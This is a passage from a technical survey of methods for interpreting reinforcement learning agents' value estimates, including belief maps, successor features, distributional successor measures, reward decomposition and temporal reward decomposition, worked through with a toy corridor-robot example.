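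This makes sense, because an agent needs features only to choose between actions. But a prediction can then interest the owner greatly and still be worthless by this standard. If the robot's battery drains at the same rate whatever the robot does, no action has an advantage with respect to the drain, so the optimal set of features need not include it, even though the owner may want to know when the battery will be empty.

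In a deterministic environment with a discount factor close to 1, the optimal features are the leading eigenvectors of M + M*, where M is the reference policy's SR over state-action pairs and M* is the same matrix with time reversed. These features describe broad variations in reward across the environment. With a discount factor near 0, the most detailed variations matter instead. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian eigenvectors and the B of forward-backward representations work well in practice because they are close to the optimal features, though generally not identical to them. His results assume the agent stays near its reference policy, and he gives no algorithm for learning the features.

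He also proves that sets of features can't be usefully compared by their average error in the Bellman equation over many random rewards. For random rewards in every state or at a single goal, this average depends only on how many independent features there are. In a world with 336 state-action pairs, any 128 independent features have an expected squared error of 336 − 128 = 208, however good or bad they are.

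Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, use eigenvectors to avoid learning successor features at all. If φᵢ is an eigenvector of the transition matrix P with eigenvalue λᵢ, one step of the dynamics multiplies it by λᵢ on average. The discounted sum is then a geometric series:

ψᵢ = φᵢ + γλᵢφᵢ + γ²λᵢ²φᵢ + … = φᵢ / (1 − γλᵢ)

Each successor feature is the present feature times a known constant. The corridor is small enough to show what this looks like. Listing the states in the order corridor, dock, stairs, its transition matrix has the eigenvectors (1, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 0.4, and (−1, 1, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 1), both with eigenvalue 0. The reward (0, 8, −8) is 4 times the first plus 8 times the second minus 8 times the third. For a robot in the corridor, the successor features are 1.25, −1 and −0.5, and the value is

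4 × 1.25 + 8 × (−1) − 8 × (−0.5) = 5 − 8 + 4 = 1

The sum is exact but misleading. The component that is 1 at the dock contributes −8, and the one that is 1 on the stairs contributes +4, although docking is the robot's only source of reward and the stairs are its only danger. Eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues remove the linear ambiguity, except for scale and sign, but the axes they pick describe how the world mixes over time. The last two vectors here share an eigenvalue, so any two independent mixtures of them would work equally well.

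Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with 84 free cells and two alternating goals. Their agents kept nearly the highest possible return through every change of goal, while an agent using Chua and colleagues' successor features and a standard deep Q-learning agent lost most of their return at each change. The method's successor features describe a fixed reference policy, in this case a random walk, but the agent follows a different policy because it acts on the resulting Q-values. It can still reach a single goal this way, but it can become trapped when the world contains both rewards and penalties. This mismatch also limits what an owner can learn from the components, which predict where a randomly moving robot would go even when the actual robot is heading straight for the dock.

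## Splitting a value by the states the agent expects to visit

An engineer who can't decide which cumulants to use can treat every state as one. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) does this to explain individual decisions of Q-learning agents. For each action, its belief map shows the states and actions the agent expects afterwards, with later ones discounted. The map is a successor representation over state-action pairs, but its training ties it to the agent's Q-values, so it can be wrong about the future and still correctly show where a Q-value came from.

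### Training the map beside the Q-table

For each state s and action a, the belief map H has a row, H(s, a), with one entry for every state-action pair. When Q-learning processes a step from s to s′, it looks up the action a* with the highest Q-value in s′ and makes its usual update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

The map then gets a matching update from the same step:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

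Here 1(s, a) is a row with a 1 for the pair (s, a) and zeros elsewhere. The step size, the discount factor and the next action are the same in both updates. The agent always takes a* from the Q-table, so the map does not affect its actions.

Yau and colleagues prove that the map accounts for the whole Q-value. Let R list the reward for each state-action pair, and suppose that a pair gives the same reward every time. The claim is that H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) for every pair, after any number of updates. This is true at the start if both tables contain only zeros. Now suppose it is true before some update. Multiplying the new row of the map by R gives

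H(s, a)·R + α (R(s, a) + γH(s′, a*)·R − H(s, a)·R) = Q(s, a) + α (r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))

because 1(s, a)·R is the reward r that the agent has just received. The right-hand side is the new Q-value. No other row changes, so the claim is still true after the update, and by induction it is always true. (The published proof omits a γ in the Q-learning step, apparently a misprint.)

The split works even when both tables are inaccurate. Suppose the corridor robot starts with zeros everywhere and a step size of 0.1, and drives straight to the dock in its first two episodes. The first visit to the dock raises the dock's Q-value to 0.8 and its own visit count to 0.1. In the second episode, the corridor's Q-value becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and its entry for the dock becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both estimates are far below the true figures for a robot that always docks, which are 4 and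 0.5, but multiplying 0.005 by the dock's reward of 8 still gives exactly 0.04. In effect, the map shows how much each reward contributes to the current Q-value, including any contribution left over from a policy the agent has since abandoned.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks. A network starts with random weights, so H·R and Q disagree before the first update, and the induction has no base case. The inductive step also fails, because an update for one state shifts the outputs for other states by different amounts in the two networks. An engineer can still measure the gap between H·R and Q on recorded states. A large gap means the map does not explain the Q-value, but a small gap is weaker evidence than the proof because errors in different entries can cancel.

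### What the agent expects and what happens

Yau and colleagues tried the maps on three standard problems. In blackjack, a state is the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The visible card stays the same throughout a hand, so the map for taking another card spreads over the totals the player might reach. In Cart Pole, the maps from a deep Q-network were fuzzier than those from a table. In the taxi game, a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a small grid. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a taxi episode in which coloured cells mark the taxi's expected future positions at each step. An engineer can subtract one action's map from another's to see how the expected futures differ.

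One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked whether the Cart Pole maps showed anything except that the agent was behaving reasonably. The reviewer also couldn't see the bias that the taxi figure was supposed to reveal, and asked why anyone needs a belief map when it is easy to run the agent and record where it goes.

Yau and colleagues addressed this with a blackjack agent trained badly, on a small, fixed buffer of stored transitions that gave it a distorted picture of the game. The agent's belief map differed from the results of a forward simulation, in which the agent plays on and a program counts the states it reaches.

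The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot has a single action, "drive on", with the same probabilities as before, including 0.2 for a fall. An engineer stores ten of its steps and trains the robot on these alone. About one in nine such samples contains no fall. Suppose the engineer's sample is one of these, with four steps in the corridor and six dockings.

| | Expected visits to corridor | Dock | Stairs | Value |
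|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map trained on the ten steps | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 3 |
| Forward simulation in the real corridor | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |

The map accounts exactly for the robot's Q-value, even though its forecast is wrong. The robot values the corridor at 3 because it has learned to expect more docking than there is and no falls. Comparing the map with the simulation also helps the engineer decide what to fix. If the simulation shows falls and the map doesn't, the robot needs more experience of the stairs. If both show the falls, the robot expects to fall and drives on anyway, so the engineer should look at the penalty or at how the robot chooses actions.

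The reviewer liked the blackjack example but called the mismatch engineered, and wanted evidence that such mismatches matter in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' verdict, repeated this request and called the mismatch a major assumption of the paper. The criticism of the evidence is fair, though agents that learn from fixed datasets do often meet situations the data cover poorly. The difficulty with deep networks seems more serious for anyone who wants to use the method. With these networks, a difference between map and simulation can come from what the agent learned or from errors in the map network alone, and users can't tell which from the picture.

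Another reviewer asked how an interpretation of a map could be shown to be false, and suggested testing it by building an agent whose aim is known beforehand or by using the map to change an agent's behaviour. Editing the map would not test the interpretation, because the agent chooses its actions from the Q-table.

The size of a belief map also limits its use. The standard taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries, while a full belief map has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million.

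### Why Q-values alone are not enough

The map takes extra memory throughout training, but Yau and colleagues prove that no general method can compute it later from the finished Q-table. Their counterexample has two equally good paths to the same reward.

Suppose a robot is in a hall that leads to a junction, and from there a left passage and a right passage both lead to the dock. Each move takes one step, the dock gives a reward of 8, and the discount factor is 0.5. At the junction, the Q-values for left and right are both 0.25 × 8 = 2. In the hall, the Q-value for driving to the junction is 1. These Q-values are the same whether the robot always turns left or always turns right, but the robot's map is different in each case. From the hall, a left-turning robot has an entry of 0.25 for the left passage and 0 for the right, and a right-turning robot has the reverse, so you can't tell from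 the Q-table alone which map is correct.

According to the abstract, "general methods for post-hoc explanations of this nature are impossible". A reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible. Both statements are true, because one failure is enough to rule out a method that works for every problem. But the result is narrower than "impossible" suggests, since it depends on a tie between optimal policies. If the left passage were one step longer, turning left would have a Q-value of 1 and turning right a Q-value of 2. Someone with the floor plan could then see from the Q-table that the robot turns right and work out every future visit.

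Exact ties are common in gridworlds, which have many equally short routes, but rare in deep networks, where small errors nearly always make one Q-value higher than the other. When two Q-values are nearly tied, a change in one from 1.999 to 2.001 hardly affects the value but moves the whole map from one passage to the other.

Even without ties, a person needs more than Q-values to tell which visits the agent expects. The floor plan gives the real transitions, which determine the visits that will happen but not the ones the agent learned to expect. Those could be recovered from the agent's values only if a single world model fit them, and many might. For the badly trained corridor robot, someone who knows the true probabilities and the robot's policy would compute an entry of 0.125 for the stairs, but the robot's own value of 3 is based on an entry of 0.

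An engineer can also freeze the policy after training and learn a new successor representation from fresh runs. This works with or without ties, but the new representation again describes what the agent will do.

### What one row of the map loses

To understand a decision, a reader will usually look at the row of the map for the current state and the chosen action. Each entry in that row is the total number of visits over time, averaged over all possible futures.

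The sum over time can hide the order of events. Consider a delivery robot that should collect a parcel and then go to a desk. In three runs out of four, it waits for a step, collects the parcel at step 2 and reaches the desk at step 3. In the remaining runs, it goes to the desk at step 1, waits, and collects the parcel at step 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the entries are

parcel: 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.21875

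desk: 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.21875

Swapping the parcel and the desk makes the robot usually go to the desk first, but both entries are still 0.21875. The robot now delivers the parcel in 25% of its runs instead of 75%, yet the map of places is the same. If the state records whether the robot is carrying a parcel, the full map has separate entries for being at the desk with a parcel and without one. A picture that shows only positions, like the coloured cells in the taxi game, adds these entries together.

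The averaging hides whether events occur together. Suppose runs in the corridor last two steps, and neither docking nor falling ends them. Docking always happens at step 1 and falling at step 2. An either-or robot docks in half of its runs and falls in the other half. A both-or-neither robot docks and then falls in half of its runs, and stays in the corridor in the other half.

| Robot and run | Corridor | Dock | Stairs | Return |
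|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or: docks, then returns to the corridor | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Either-or: waits, then falls | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −2 |
| **Either-or: average** | 1.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Both-or-neither: docks, then falls | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Both-or-neither: stays in the corridor | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both-or-neither: average** | 1.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |

The two robots have identical average rows and values. Their entries for the dock and the stairs also match those of the original corridor robot, which can dock or fall in a run but not both. Yet the either-or robot ends half its runs with a loss, and the both-or-neither robot never does. Reading "dock 0.25, stairs 0.125" as two alternatives would therefore be correct for the either-or robot but not for the both-or-neither robot.

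Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise belief maps for ignoring time and instead predict an expected outcome for each future step. These predictions would distinguish the two delivery robots but not the two corridor robots, because each corridor robot has a 50% chance of docking at step 1 and a 50% chance of falling at step 2.

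The missing information is in the other rows. In the dock's row, the entry for the stairs is 0.5 for the both-or-neither robot and 0 for the either-or robot. In a large world, though, nobody has exact values for every row, and few people would trace a chain of rows to find out whether two events occur together.

### Keeping the runs apart

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of the return instead of its average. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) applies this to visits. For each starting state, its distributional successor measure gives the possible lists of discounted visits in a single run, with the probability of each list. The paper multiplies every entry by 1 − γ so that the visits in an endless run add up to 1. In the table of corridor robots, this measure keeps the rows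 for individual runs, whereas an ordinary successor representation keeps only the averages. In the paper's example, an agent in a T-shaped maze goes to the fork, then turns back with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 or left with probability 1/3. The result has three lists of visits, and the ordinary representation is their average, weighted by these probabilities.

For any reward that is a fixed function of the state, multiplying each list by the rewards gives the distribution of returns without new learning. The return is 4 or −2 with equal probability for the either-or robot, and 2 or 0 for the both-or-neither robot. The method fails when rewards are random, because the reward an agent receives can be correlated with the path it takes.

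A distribution over lists often also restores the order of events. If the robot visited the parcel and the desk once each in a run, and their entries are 0.25 and 0.125, it collected the parcel first. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, a visit at step 2 counts only 1% more than a visit at step 3, so small errors or repeated visits would hide the order.

Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with several neural networks, each of which generates states from one kind of run. The networks are trained together so that they cover the different futures. In a windy gridworld where gusts push the agent into one of four corners, the networks separated these futures, while networks trained independently all predicted roughly the same average. In a pendulum task with new rewards, the predicted return distributions were much more accurate than those from simulating runs in a learned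 world model, whose errors built up over time.

In the gridworld, Wiltzer and colleagues also compared two policies on a reward not used in training. One policy had the higher average return, and the other did better in the worst 40% of outcomes. The distributional method got both rankings right. An ordinary successor representation can rank policies only by their averages, so it would put the same policy first in both rankings and get one wrong.

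Only the joint distribution of the components shows which values occur in the same run. Some earlier methods learned a separate distribution for each component, but those distributions are the same for both corridor robots. Each robot has a dock entry of 0.5 in half its runs and 0 in the rest, and a stairs entry of 0.25 in half its runs and 0 in the rest.

Joint distributions are harder to learn, since a grid with 50 bins for each of 10 components would have 50¹⁰ cells. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by four of the same researchers, gives practical algorithms with convergence guarantees. One represents the distribution by a set of sample points. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of points and grows only polynomially with the number of components. The usual analysis of grid-based learning fails for more than one component,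 and the researchers repaired it by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights add to 1.

Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, compare joint distributions by projecting them onto lines in random directions. Comparing n samples along one line takes about n log n operations, while an exact comparison in the full space can take up to n³ log n. The two corridor robots look the same when projected onto the dock axis or the stairs axis, but every other direction separates them. For example, if we add the two entries, the either-or robot has totals of 0.5 and 0.25, and the both-or-neither robot has 0.75 and 0. Debes and Tuytelaars prove that learning with these projections converges when all components share a discount factor, and they test it on a small chain, an image-based gridworld and some Atari games.

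For explanation, it also matters whose future the distribution describes. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the distribution of outcomes in a dataset, including outcomes that combine parts of different recorded runs. A second network then picks actions to achieve the best outcome for a new reward. The method assumes a deterministic world, so the spread in outcomes comes from the choices recorded in the data. If half of the outcomes include a fall, the data contain ways to fall, but this is little evidence about whether the agent will fall.

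### Limiting visits for safety

Unlike belief maps, which don't affect the agent's choices, the method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses expected visits to keep an agent out of dangerous areas. The method, SafeDSR, learns successor features M(s, a) instead of counting visits to individual states. It also learns two sets of weights, one that turns M into the expected reward Q and one that turns it into the expected cost K. The agent picks the action with the highest Q − λK. After each episode, the penalty λ rises if the cost was over a budget and falls if it was under.

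Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in mazes of one, two and three rooms, where the agent may take at most five steps in marked areas. In one room, the best existing methods reached the goal within that limit in over 80% of runs at the end of training, against about 70% for SafeDSR. SafeDSR was the only method to exceed 60% in two rooms and the only one to exceed 30% in three. However, the researchers tuned SafeDSR but ran most of the other methods with default settings. They also suspect that the other methods explored too little, so SafeDSR's lead in the larger mazes may not be due entirely to successor features.

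Separating visits from costs is most useful when the dangerous areas move. When Girstl and colleagues changed the marked area from a diamond to a square, they refitted only the reward and cost weights, and the agent adapted quickly. Refitting only the weights has limits, because the stored visits reflect the old policy and the agent may have no useful features for places it used to avoid. Training the features beforehand on random observations from the whole maze helped.

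SafeDSR limits the expected cost, which, like a single row of a belief map, doesn't show how runs differ. An average cost of 5 can mean a cost of 5 in every run, or a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and none in the others. Girstl and colleagues evaluate their agents more strictly, by counting the runs that reach the goal within the budget, but the agents' predictions contain only the average.

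## Splitting a value by reward source and by time

An engineer can also split a value without tracking where the agent goes. If the reward is a sum of named parts, such as a bonus for docking and a penalty for falling, the engineer can split the value by source. Because rewards arrive one step at a time, the engineer can also split it by when they arrive. For the first corridor robot, whose value is 1, both splits fit in one table.

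| Contribution to value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking (+8) | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 2 |
| Falling (−8) | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.032 | −0.008 | −1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 1 |

Reward decomposition learns the right-hand column, and temporal decomposition learns the bottom row.

### One Q-function for each part of the reward

Suppose the reward is a sum of parts, R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ. For each part c, let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of that part alone when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

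Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

Each Q_c is a GVF whose cumulant is one part of the reward and whose policy is the agent's own. Its label comes from the reward code, so the label is as reliable as that code.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents this way to simplify their design. Each of several subagents has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds these up and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent as a whole reaches the best policy if the subagents use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If each subagent instead runs Q-learning on its own reward, the agent generally ends up with a worse policy.

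To see the problem, suppose a robot at a junction can drive left to its dock for a reward of 8 or right to a parcel for a reward of 6. Either choice ends the episode. The robot can also wait one step. The discount factor is 0.9. Each cell below gives the dock part plus the parcel part of the value.

| Action | Each part under its own best policy | Both parts under the joint policy |
|---|---|---|
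| Drive left | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Drive right | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Wait | 7.2 + 5.4 = 12.6 | 7.2 + 0 = 7.2 |

In the middle column, the dock part is calculated as if the robot will turn left after waiting, and the parcel part as if it will turn right. Waiting seems to keep both rewards available, so the robot waits at every step and never collects either. In the last column, both parts are calculated as if the robot will take the action with the highest total, which is turning left.

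Sarsa avoids this mistake, but it has a drawback for explanation because its parts include the consequences of the random actions the agent takes to explore while learning. An agent that walks beside a cliff will therefore have a negative cliff part even if it never falls after training, when the random moves stop. Less exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

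In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted an older multi-agent algorithm to get parts that describe the finished agent. After a step from s to s′, their method finds the one action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in s′ and uses it to update every part:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α (r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table, each part converges to its true value under the optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. The usual proof for Q-learning covers the total but not the parts, because early in learning an update may not bring a part closer to its final value. They show that it does after a finite number of updates. If two actions tie for best, the parts depend on which one the agent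 takes. With a parcel worth 8, for example, the value of waiting could split into 7.2 + 0 or 0 + 7.2.

### A cliff and a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. One used their joint update, one used Sarsa, and one let each part follow its own best policy, as a 2017 system called Hybrid Reward Architecture did to speed up learning. The first test was a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures, small enough that they could compute the true parts for each agent's current policy. The joint and Sarsa agents learned the best policy, and their parts had almost no error. The third agent failed to learn the best policy, and its parts had large errors.

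The parts also showed why this agent failed. In a cell directly below a treasure, it drove into the wall until the episode ran out. Its gold part was high for every action that didn't end the episode, because that part was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold later, while the treasure part was calculated as if it would take the treasure. The waiting robot got stuck for the same reason.

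The second test was Lunar Lander, with the reward split into eight parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues explained a choice by subtracting each part of one action's value from the same part of another's. They then reduced these differences to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the chosen action's disadvantages. They expected the crash penalty to matter most near the landing pad, but the agent's decisions there depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for such things as low speed that guide the agent during training. This is useful to know even about an agent that lands well, because shaping rewards are only a stand-in for what the designer wants.

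In the agent whose parts followed their own policies, they also found large positive values for parts that could only be penalties. They traced these to the optimizer, the program that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Splitting the value makes this error, which would be nearly invisible in the total, easy to spot because a part called "velocity penalty" should never be positive.

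### Large parts with little influence

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended reward decomposition to actor-critic agents in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. These agents have a critic network that estimates Q-values and an actor network that learns to choose actions with high estimates. Giving the critic one output per part of the reward made the agents worse. One reason was that the algorithm they started from trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, to guard against overestimation. Suppose one critic has parts of 5 and 1 and the other has parts of 2 and 4. Both totals are 6, but taking the lower figure for each part gives a total of only 3. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the parts from whichever critic had the lower total. They also changed how training combines the parts' gradients, so that improving one part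 does less harm to another. With both changes, the agents did slightly better on average than ordinary ones across eight control tasks.

The size of a part is a poor guide to its effect on a decision. A steady battery drain, for example, can be a large part of the value but is the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a part's influence by removing it from the total and recording how much this changes the direction in which the critic pushes the actor.

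They used this measure on a simulated two-legged robot that tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, apparently because an untrained robot falls often and rarely walks. When they cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made more progress early on. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the reward was getting closer. The simulator waits many steps before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic's input didn't indicate how long was left. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction.

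In an actor-critic agent, the parts of the value help train the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without them, so editing a part after training doesn't change what the agent does. In the agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues, the parts add up to the Q-values used to choose each action, so editing a part can change the agent's next action.

Reward decomposition also requires a reward with more than one part. A game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise has only one source of reward, so splitting the Q-value by source leaves it unchanged, though the Q-value can still be split by time.

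### The next N rewards

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition, which replaces each Q-value with a vector. The first N entries are the expected discounted rewards at this step and each of the next N − 1 steps. The last entry, the remainder, is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

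Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95 and N = 4, the vectors are:

| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | Remainder | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes yield 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down only because the coins come sooner, and the values 3.26 and 3.52 alone don't show this.

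To learn the vector, the agent uses the fact that a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move. Let v₀, …, v_N be the vector for the next state and its best action. The training target for the present state is

(r, γv₀, γv₁, …, γv_{N−2}, γ(v_{N−1} + v_N))

The next state's vector is discounted and shifted one place to the right, the reward just received becomes the first entry, and the last two entries are added together. After the drone's first move down, for instance, the next state's vector is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0). Discounting it gives (0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0), and shifting it gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), which is the row in the table. Training has to compare the vectors entry by entry. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the entries, the network didn't learn the right vector, because many vectors have the same sum.

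A longer vector covers more future steps but needs more outputs. Alternatively, each entry can sum w consecutive rewards, so that N entries cover N × w steps. To cover 30 steps, the vector needs 30 entries of one step each or 6 entries of five steps each. Grouping the drone's rewards in pairs gives (0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) for down, which still shows that the coins come earlier but no longer separates the second coin from the third.

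The discount factor helps determine how many time steps the vector should cover. Towers and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and N = 40. For an agent that earns rewards at a steady rate, the remainder holds 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of the Q-value, so a plot of the 40 steps shows only a third of the value the agent compares between actions. If each entry grouped six steps, the same 40 entries would cover 240 steps and 91% of the Q-value.

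### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues didn't train their Atari agents from scratch. They started from published deep Q-networks and used each one as a teacher. The new network first learned from a million of the teacher's stored steps, with an extra penalty for choosing differently from the teacher, and then played for four million steps itself. With N = 25 and ungrouped rewards, one training run per game ended with these average scores:

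| Game | Teacher | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

In tests with three runs per setting, neither longer vectors nor larger groups significantly lowered the final score. Training was about 10% slower than with an ordinary deep Q-network.

The vectors show some of the timing of play. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues subtracted the vector for firing from the vector for doing nothing. The agent expected an early reward if it fired and a slightly later one if it did nothing, after which the two vectors converged. It apparently expected to fire a moment later anyway, so the choice mattered little.

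They also mapped which parts of the screen affected each entry. In one Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead, which makes sense. But in a position near the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and they couldn't explain why. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the vector in words for readers without a technical background.

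### What carries over to the original agent

All these explanations describe the retrained copy, so they apply to the original agent only as far as the two are similar. Scores alone can't establish that similarity, but the copies scored between 3% and 13% more than their teachers, so they probably play somewhat differently.

The copies' Q-values were also close to the teachers', which is better evidence but still not conclusive. The drone's two routes differ by only 0.26 in value, so a copy whose Q-values are too high for one route and too low for the other, each by just over 0.13, could fly up while the original flies down. The copy's vector would then correctly describe a late reward that the original will never collect. Even if the two agents choose the same action now, they may choose differently ten steps later, which would affect the later entries.

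An engineer can test this by running both agents from the same position and comparing their actions over the next N steps. If the actions match, the copy's vector at least describes the right future. The vector still doesn't show what the original network computed, because that network never had separate entries for separate steps. If the goal is to deploy an agent that people can inspect, the simplest solution is to use the copy.

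### When an expected reward is a probability

Towers and colleagues read some entries as the agent's confidence that it will get a reward. This works only for some kinds of reward. Suppose a charging mat always gives a reward of 0.5, and a dock gives 1 in half of all runs and 0 in the rest. The expected reward is 0.5 in both cases, even though only the mat's reward is certain.

If the only possible rewards at a step are 0 and 1, an expected reward of 0.5 means an even chance of getting the reward. If the reward is either 0 or a known amount b, its probability is the expected reward, with the discount removed, divided by b. Deep Q-networks for Atari clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so in a game with whole-number scores and no penalties, every reward becomes 0 or 1. The entry is then a probability of scoring, but it no longer reflects how many points would be scored. If penalties are possible,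 an entry of 0 can mean that there will be no reward or penalty, or that a gain and a loss are equally likely.

Grouping time steps also makes the entries ambiguous. When each entry covers two steps, a 1 can mean one certain reward or an even chance of two rewards or none. The same ambiguity appears across ungrouped entries, where 0.5 at each of two neighbouring steps can mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or two rewards in half the runs and none in the others.

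The word "confidence" can also mislead because the entry is an estimate of how often a reward will arrive, and a poorly trained network can output 0.5 just as a well-trained one can. In some Breakout and Seaquest positions, the expected rewards were low and spread over several steps. Towers and colleagues say further work must determine whether more training would sharpen these predictions or whether randomness in the game prevents it.

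### Predicting chosen events at each step

The Temporal Policy Decomposition of Ruggeri and colleagues avoids both the retrained copy and the ambiguous 0.5. It explains an existing policy without changing it, and predicts any outcome the engineer chooses at each future step up to a limit. An outcome can be a quantity, such as fuel used, or an event. An event counts as 1 if it happens at that step and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability that it happens at that step.

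The learning rule works one horizon at a time. Let F₀(s, a) be the expected outcome at the present step, and F_h(s, a) the expected outcome h steps later. After a recorded step from s to s′,

F_h(s, a) ← F_h(s, a) + α (F_{h−1}(s′, π(s′)) − F_h(s, a))

where π(s′) is the action that the policy being explained would take in s′. This is the same shift by one place that Towers and colleagues use, without the discount and the remainder. The prediction for three steps ahead learns from the one for two steps ahead, and so on down to an outcome that the agent observes directly. No prediction serves as part of its own target, although an error at a short horizon still passes to the longer ones.

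The recorded action a can be one that the policy would not choose. If the data contain a rejected action, the method can learn what would follow from it and compare that sequence with the one that would follow from the policy's choice.

For the corridor robot and the event "falls down the stairs", the predictions for one, two and three steps ahead are 0.2, 0.08 and 0.032. Over all steps they add up to one in three, the true chance of a fall. Discounted by 0.5 per step, they become 0.1, 0.02, 0.004 and so on, and add up to the SR's 0.125. An owner can calculate both totals from the sequence, and can also see that most of the danger comes at the first step.

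Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of the taxi game that includes fuel. They report that the learned predictions were accurate and made it clearer what the taxi planned to do after a given action. They also report that the predictions showed how different outcomes contributed to the taxi's reward, which can help a designer adjust the reward. The predictions are still averages, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting full distributions in future work.

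An engineer who has a simulator can split an existing agent's value without training any predictions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks with two pumps. A language model rewrites the reward code to return each part of the reward separately. The program then runs the original policy forward and records every part at every step. The result is a full table like the one for the corridor, split by source and time.

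The simulation step comes from an earlier method that generates the most probable future. That is reasonable for water tanks, which behave predictably, but it would be a poor choice for the corridor, where a fall is never the robot's most probable next move. The row for falling would be left empty. Averaging over many random runs would fill it in.

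## Making an agent decide through its own predictions

A predictor that learns alongside a robot's controller can be accurate without affecting where the robot drives. Lin and colleagues' embedded self-prediction (ESP) model instead computes every Q-value from a set of GVFs, so the agent can't compare actions without using those predictions.

### Accurate predictions beside poor decisions

In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained a network with several outputs in deterministic grid worlds. One output predicts which cells the agent can reach within a given number of steps, and another chooses actions. The network learned from questions about the world, from rewards, or from both. The overlap in the table is the number of cells in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in either.

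| Training | Overlap for reachable cells | Episode return |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Rewards only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
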